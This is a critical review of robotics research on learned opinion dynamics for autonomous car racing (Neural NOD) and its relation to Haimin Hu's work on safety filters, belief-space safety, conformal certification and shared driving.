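The first version of the paper compares two example races with the same starting positions. With Neural NOD, the ego car's weights on overtaking and on the outside line rise quickly. The car speeds up, moves to the outside and passes.

With MLP-IG, the weight on overtaking starts high but falls as the ego car approaches the rival. The ego car heads for the inside, closer to the fastest line around the corner, where it has little room between the rival and the edge of the track. The rival moves to defend the inside, and the two cars collide.

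Hu and colleagues blame the crash on both the hesitation and the choice of side, so the example doesn't show that faster commitment alone would have prevented it. A car that committed firmly to the inside could have hit the same rival sooner. They call the race representative, but MLP-IG drove safely in 95 of 100 races against familiar rivals and in 82 against aggressive ones, so the race illustrates how it fails rather than how it usually drives.

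Another example replays a rival's driving from the human recordings. The rival defends the inside, and Neural NOD takes the ego car around the outside, much as the human driver had done. This is an easier test than the main races because a replayed rival can't react to the ego car.

The last experiment is an endurance race over one full lap, modelled on the video game *Real Racing 3*. The ego car tries to finish quickly and to overtake as many rivals as possible. Whenever it passes a rival, that car disappears and a new one appears ahead. Each planner drove the lap once:

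| Planner | Lap time | Overtakes | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural NOD | 101.4 s | 9 | 0 |
| MLP-IG | 114.2 s | 7 | 2 |
| Cloning | 110.1 s | 9 | 3 |

Hu and colleagues say this result validates their hypothesis about performance, but one lap per planner is too little evidence for that. A planner with an 18% chance of an unsafe encounter with each rival, the rate for MLP-IG against aggressive rivals, would still get past nine in a row without incident about one time in six.

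A potential weakness of opinion dynamics is that a strong opinion can persist when it should change. During the lap, the network for starting opinions resets the ego car's opinions whenever a new rival appears, so a strong opinion about one rival can't carry over to the next. The problem remains within a single encounter. For future work, Hu and colleagues propose adding a slower, opposing feedback to attention, which would let the car forget an old decision.

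### What the races leave untested

MLP-IG differs from Neural NOD in that it lacks both memory and the NOD equation, so the gain in overtaking could come from either. Testing a network with memory but without the NOD equation would separate the two explanations. Hu and colleagues suggest a suitable network for predicting slow rivals, and it could also be used in the ego car for this test.

The experiments also don't include a race against an older opinion model with fixed parameters. "Think Deep and Fast" leaves out the game-induced model that Hu, Nakamura and colleagues built in 2023, on the grounds that it needs mutually exclusive options and extra computation during the race. But inside and outside are mutually exclusive options, and with two cars the model would have to solve only four games at each step, as many as in the 2023 simulation of two cars choosing between toll booths.

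Two other planners would have been tough opponents. The main method of Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora infers other drivers' objectives during the encounter. With three cars, it took 0.081 seconds per plan on average, within the 0.1 seconds available to the racing planner. *Blending Data-Driven Priors in Dynamic Games* (Lidard, Hu and colleagues, 2024) combines a game planner with a policy learned from data, which helps the planner escape when it gets stuck on a poor option. This planner ran ten times a second on the same model of processor as the one used in the racing experiments.

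The largest gap is that none of the metrics measures how long the car took to commit, how often its plan switched sides or how many races ended in deadlock, even though Princeton Engineering's *Data drives quicker, safer decisions for race cars and robots* (2024) gives the project's aim as "split-second breaking of costly decision-making deadlocks". Quicker decisions would be expected to produce more overtakes, but so would better choices of side.

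Such measurements would not be difficult to make, because both game planners produce a new planned path at every step and Neural NOD also produces opinions. In the 2023 toll-booth simulation, Hu, Nakamura and colleagues plotted when each car's opinion left neutral, about 7 seconds into the run for one car and 10 seconds for the other. In *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether an agent guided by opinions ends up in a role compatible with its partner's. The racing results also don't include how often the learned attention exceeded the critical value in Theorem 1, so they can't show whether the theorem's condition held when the car succeeded.

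All the races took place in simulation. People contributed training data, but no one raced against Neural NOD. *Dreaming to Assist* (DeCastro, Silva and colleagues, 2024), a racing paper that shares some authors with *Think Deep and Fast*, also tested its driving assistant without live participants. It used synthetic drivers, and their opponents replayed recorded human laps and couldn't react.

Neural NOD could have been tested against human drivers. *Computational Teaching for Driving via Multi-Task Imitation Learning* (2024) had 15 people drive a simulated Thunderhill track to test whether automated coaching improved their driving. In a similar set-up, Neural NOD could race a person, who might bluff, hesitate or change tactics after a few laps.

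## Where the paper stands in Hu's work on safe robots

At its best, Neural NOD drove safely in 95 of 100 races. That rate would be unacceptable for a car on a public road, and Hu's research programme starts from the view that a percentage isn't enough. In *From Gambits to Assurances*, a research statement for the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Hu (2025) asks whether an autonomous vehicle is good enough if it avoids hitting a fallen cyclist 99.9% of the time, and whether that would still count as success if the vehicle always stopped until the cyclist moved away.

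Hu argues that robots among people need firm safety guarantees as well as good statistics, and that the guarantees should hold under operating conditions that engineers have vetted. In AIhub's *Interview with Haimin Hu* (2025), he compares these conditions to the ones for bridges, power plants and elevators. But a robot can be very safe by standing still, so Hu also wants it to learn about the people around it while it moves. It should plan jointly over the physical state (where everyone is and how fast they are moving) and the information state (the robot's current estimates about the others).

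*Think Deep and Fast* belongs to a different part of this programme. Hu cites it, along with the 2023 opinion model, under "rapid alignment and disambiguation", and cites other papers for safety guarantees. The description is fair, since the paper's theorem is about leaving indecision and its opinions settle which of several plausible courses the cars will take.

### A cost and an override

In Neural NOD, avoiding a collision is one term in the ego car's cost function, and a strong enough opinion can outweigh it. A safety filter overrides a planned action that could lead to a failure, rather than weighing that risk against other goals.

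One common design uses a margin g(x), which is negative when the robot has failed, for instance by hitting something. From this margin, the designer computes a value function:

$$V(x)=\min\Big\{g(x),\;\max_{u^e}\min_{u^o}V\big(f(x,u^e,u^o)\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $u^e$ is the ego robot's action and $u^o$ is the other agent's. V(x) is the smallest margin that the robot can guarantee from state x if it acts optimally and the other agent acts to make that margin as small as possible. Before the robot acts, the filter checks V for the state the planned action would lead to. If V is above a threshold, the robot takes the planned action. Otherwise a fallback policy takes over, even if the planner strongly favours overtaking.

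Hu points out that a planner that doesn't account for the safety filter may keep triggering it, and every last-minute manoeuvre delays the robot. His earlier work therefore gave the planner predictions of when the filter would intervene, so that the robot could change course beforehand.

### Opinions and beliefs

An opinion in Neural NOD measures how committed an agent is. Despite its name, it isn't quite the kind of information state Hu wants, which would represent what the robot believes about another agent.

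For example, an ego car approaches a corner behind a rival that may or may not defend the inside. The ego car starts with a 50% belief that the rival will defend. The rival then drifts inwards, which is three times as likely if it is defending as if it isn't. Bayes' rule raises the belief to 75%, which is what the evidence justifies.

With high attention, by contrast, the same drift could push the ego car's opinion of the outside line from near zero to full commitment within a second. The car would then be committed to the outside while its belief still gave a one-in-four chance that the inside would stay open. Committing this early can be sensible, since the gap may close before the car is certain, but a strong opinion is not evidence that the choice is right.

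Neural NOD also assigns opinions to the rival, which are easy to mistake for the ego car's beliefs about the rival. An opinion of zero means that the rival is neutral, so it can't represent a case where the rival has firmly chosen a side but the ego car doesn't know which. A belief can represent that case by giving each side a probability of 50%.

### Two cars and two toll booths

Hu, Nakamura and colleagues deliberately mixed the two ideas in the 2023 model. They turned each car's opinions into probabilities, which they interpreted as the car's degree of indecision. They also replaced Bayesian inference with their opinion equation. They considered Bayesian inference intractable for general distributions and dependent on a likelihood model that is hard to define.

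Their example has two cars approaching a toll station with two booths. The cars can choose booths in four combinations, and the planner solves a game for each combination to find each car's cost. The opinions then move in the direction that lowers each car's expected cost, so the costs determine the couplings between the cars and nobody has to choose them by hand.

Suppose that a car pays 30 if both choose the same booth and 10 if they choose different ones. (These numbers are made up.) When both cars are neutral, the formula gives each a coupling of

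$$\frac{-30-30+10+10}{16}=-2.5.$$

This negative coupling steers the cars to different booths. With a damping of 1, neutrality becomes unstable once attention exceeds 0.2.

Attention depends on the price of indecision, which is the ratio of the expected cost of a car's current mix of choices to the cost of its best choice, assuming the other car makes the least favourable choice. In the example, an undecided car has an expected cost of 20 when its best choice has a cost of 10, so the price is 2 and attention rises. Far from the station, all the options have the same cost. The price is then 1, attention fades and the cars stay neutral until the decision matters.

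In one simulation, the cars preferred different booths, but the second car cut in front of the first, which settled for its less preferred booth. When the first car's planner also accounted for how the car's actions would change the opinions, the car found a more efficient path to its preferred booth.

The model requires mutually exclusive options and a separate game for every combination of choices, which would mean 27 games for three cars with three options each. It also can't make good use of recorded driving, and its stability results cover only two agents with two options. Neural NOD removes the limits on options, computation and data.

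But the older model had a useful property that Neural NOD lacks. If the coupling between the cars isn't too strong, a pair of commitments in the older model is stable when each car favours the booth with the lower cost, given the other's choice. Neural NOD's theorem doesn't establish that a commitment lowers the car's cost, so that link has to come from training.

### A filter that uses what the robot learns

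Unlike an overconfident planner, an ordinary safety filter is too cautious, because it guards against everything the other agent could physically do, even after that agent has made its intention obvious. *Deception Game* (2023), by Hu, Zhang and colleagues, introduced a filter that also takes the robot's belief into account.

*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) explains this belief-space safety filter with a car that meets a person crossing a highway. The car must infer whether the person is on foot or riding a Segway, and which of nine points they are heading for. In the model, a pedestrian can move at up to 2 metres per second and a Segway rider at up to 8.

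The car watches the person move and updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule. When the probability of a hypothesis falls below 20%, the filter stops guarding against the actions that only this hypothesis allows. So once the probability that the person is a pedestrian exceeds 80%, the filter no longer guards against a dash at 8 metres per second. The value function also includes future belief updates, so the filter can let the car continue if the car will learn enough while it still has time to brake.

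An opponent can exploit this, as the title *Deception Game* suggests. Hu trained a simulated adversary by reinforcement learning, and it learned to move in ways that kept the car's belief close to uniform. In 1,000 trials against an adversary of this kind, the results were:

| Filter | Safe trials | Completed within 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-space filter | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Filter using only the physical state | 77.7% | 37.6% |

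The gap in safety is about 11 standard errors, too large to be due to chance. The result is surprising because a filter designed for the worst case should be safer. An exact worst-case filter would never fail from a state correctly classed as safe. But both filters here are neural networks that approximate the exact solution, and the approximation seems to have worked much worse when the opponent could do anything at any time.

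The belief-space filter was designed to give guarantees, but it failed in about one trial in 18 against an opponent that was trying to cause a failure.

### What the certificate covers

In theory, the belief-space filter guarantees safety if the value function is exact and the opponent's action is always among those the filter is still guarding against. A neural network breaks the first condition, and a slow or mistaken inference breaks the second. Hu therefore uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to estimate how often the whole system fails and to put an upper limit on that rate.

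The procedure samples N starting states that the filter classes as safe, simulates each encounter for ten seconds and counts the failures, k. It then certifies a failure rate ε that satisfies

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\,\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{N-i}\le\beta.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true failure rate were ε. Hu sets β to 0.00001, so the procedure has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of certifying a rate that is too low.

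Of 20,000 simulations, 438 ended in failure, an observed safety rate of 97.81%. The certified rate was slightly lower, at 97.34%. Most of the failures were caused by the car's inference going wrong. This happened in only 475 simulations, but 338 of them were unsafe. When the inference was right, about one simulation in 200 failed.

Hu improves on this by certifying only the starting states where the inference is likely to work. He trained a classifier to predict which states those are, and it rejected 4.67% of the starting states. In 20,000 new simulations from the accepted states, 107 failed, and the certified safety rate rose to 99.21%. For a rejected state, the robot can switch to a more cautious filter or, in assisted driving, return control to the driver.

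Part of the gain therefore comes from rejecting the hardest cases. A designer could also do this without a classifier, by raising the filter's safety threshold everywhere. Hu shows that his method rejects far fewer starting states at the same level of certified safety, which is an advantage for a robot that has to reach a destination.

The certificate holds for one fixed opponent policy. Hu expects less aggressive opponents to cause no more failures, and in practice this is often true, but the certificate doesn't cover people who behave in ways the simulated adversary never tried. The method also assumes that the filter's interventions don't change the distribution of encounters, which is a strong assumption for a filter meant for interaction. Hu suggests using newer versions of conformal prediction that relax it.

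This is still a percentage, and lower than the 99.9% that Hu questioned in 2025. His certificate is a careful statistical statement about a learned system, but it falls short of the firm assurance his programme requires.

### Putting opinions under a filter

A safety filter would be a natural addition to Neural NOD. Neural NOD would choose which side to pass on and plan the pass, and the filter would check each action before the car carried it out. Hu and colleagues do not test this combination.

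Combining the two would take more than simply adding one to the other. A car alongside can always swerve, so a filter that guarded against the rival's worst possible move would probably forbid most passes. A belief-space filter could allow more of them, but a racing driver could exploit it by bluffing. And if a strong opinion kept pushing the car towards a gap that the filter kept blocking, the conflict would make the car waver again.

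Hu's group has since found a way to reduce this last problem in a different kind of planner. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots to play a game in which each tries to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses at once. They first trained a safety filter, then trained the playing policy with the filter on, and kept the same filter when the robot played. The policy could therefore learn to play well despite the filter's overrides.

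In simulation, these robots had a higher win rate than those trained with eight other safe-learning methods, and Wu and colleagues also tested one against a human opponent. They prove that a perfect filter doesn't make a player exploitable as long as both players take only safe actions. This weakens the objection that a filter must make a competitive robot overly cautious, although a learned filter isn't perfect and an opponent may take unsafe actions. Their policies don't use opinion dynamics. The equivalent for Neural NOD would be to include the filter in the inverse game during training.

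Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) have built something closer to the missing combination for aircraft. Their paper, *Integrating Opinion Dynamics into Safety Control for Decentralized Airplane Encounter Resolution*, starts from a problem that safety filters cause. When two planes on crossing routes each turn just enough to stay safe, they can end up flying side by side, each blocking the other's way.

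Their solution gives each plane an opinion about whether to pass on the left or the right. Attention is zero while the plane's desired heading is safe. It rises when that heading becomes unsafe, and is highest when the direction to the other plane stops changing, the sign of a block. The opinion then turns the desired heading to one side, and the filter corrects the result to the nearest safe heading. Because the filter always acts last, a strong opinion can't push the plane into an unsafe turn.

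In 200 random simulated encounters, no plane became blocked or broke the safety limit, and each saved 19.7% of its flying time on average. This is good evidence that opinions and filters can help each other, at least in a simple setting. The planes fly at constant speed, and the analysis covers two planes, each of which has access to the other's opinion. But in the simulations, each plane had to estimate the other's opinion from its heading.

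Qi and colleagues designed these opinion equations by hand and left learned ones to future work. In their 2026 paper on layered strategies, Qi, Sun and colleagues say experts have had to tailor such combinations to each task. Neural NOD's training method could remove some of that work.

### Letting go of a decision

A filter can stop a bad commitment from causing a crash, but it doesn't fix the weakness that Hu and colleagues acknowledge, which is that an opinion can persist after the reason for it is gone. The aircraft model avoids this by cutting attention to zero when the conflict is over, so the opinion fades.

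Leonard, a co-author of *Think Deep and Fast*, has since worked on a more general solution. Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard (2026), in *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments*, consider robots that cross paths in a crowded space. Each robot keeps to its path and decides only whether to speed up (z > 0) or slow down (z < 0):

$$\tau_z\dot z=-\rho_z z+\tanh(u\,h),\qquad \tau_u\dot u=-\rho_u u+u_0+\kappa_u z^2.$$

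Here u is attention, and h is the evidence of a conflict, which the robot computes from its neighbours' positions and velocities. The evidence is positive if the robot is on course to arrive first and negative if later. The other symbols are constants that set the speed and strength of the response.

In Neural NOD, an opinion sustains itself by feeding directly back into itself. The important difference here is that the decision affects itself only through attention, which multiplies the evidence, and through the robots' motion. A robot that is slightly ahead speeds up, which puts it further ahead and strengthens the case for it to go first. Once the robots have passed each other, h falls to zero, so nothing sustains the decision and z returns to zero.

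Sinhmar and colleagues derive conditions on sensing range, feedback strength and the robots' ability to change speed under which they prove that the robots never collide and that every conflict is resolved in finite time. Neural NOD's theorem, by contrast, covers only the start of a decision. In 250 simulated runs with 4 to 32 robots, every robot reached its goal without a safety violation.

They also tested the method on six small wheeled robots. In two trials, the robots' starting positions differed by no more than 2.5 centimetres, yet the same robot crossed first in one trial and last in the other. Tiny differences had determined the order, as the theory predicts.

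The guarantee doesn't carry over to racing, because it requires every agent to cooperate and use the same method. It also excludes head-on encounters, and a robot that only changes speed can't choose between the inside and the outside of a corner. A racing robot could still follow the principle that a decision should last only as long as the evidence for it. In Neural NOD, this might mean limiting self-reinforcement or making it depend on whether the gap is still open.

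### Sharing the wheel with a person

Hu and colleagues also suggest using Neural NOD in shared driving, where a person and an automated system control the car together. The system would represent the driver's intentions as opinions, quickly adopt the driver's goal and make its own intention clear. Hu has long wanted to build something like this. He told AIhub that *Future GPX Cyber Formula*, a favourite racing anime from his childhood, gave him the idea of an AI co-pilot that adapts to its driver and makes the driver better.

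Most of the people who wrote *Think Deep and Fast* went on to work on the safety side of this idea. *Safety with Agency* (2025), by Oh, Lidard, Hu and colleagues, applies a safety filter to assisted motorsport. Hu groups it with filters that adjust an action smoothly as the vehicle nears the edge of the safe set, whereas the switching filter in his pedestrian example replaces the planned action entirely. The difference matters more when a person is at the wheel, because they have to keep driving during the correction.

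Such a filter can work without estimating which side the driver wants to pass on, but an assistant that helps with the pass needs that estimate. If the assistant used Neural NOD, there would be a new risk that it could commit quickly to a misreading of the driver. A driver who hangs back, for example, may be giving up on a pass or preparing one. The assistant would therefore need a belief about what the driver wants as well as an opinion about what to do, and it should probably hold back its help while that belief is uncertain.

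Hu plans a gentler form of assistance that would suit this uncertainty. An outer layer would guide the person away from danger with visual highlights, sounds or light touches. A driver can ignore a mistaken cue of this kind much more easily than a mistaken turn of the wheel. An inner layer would take physical control only as a last resort.
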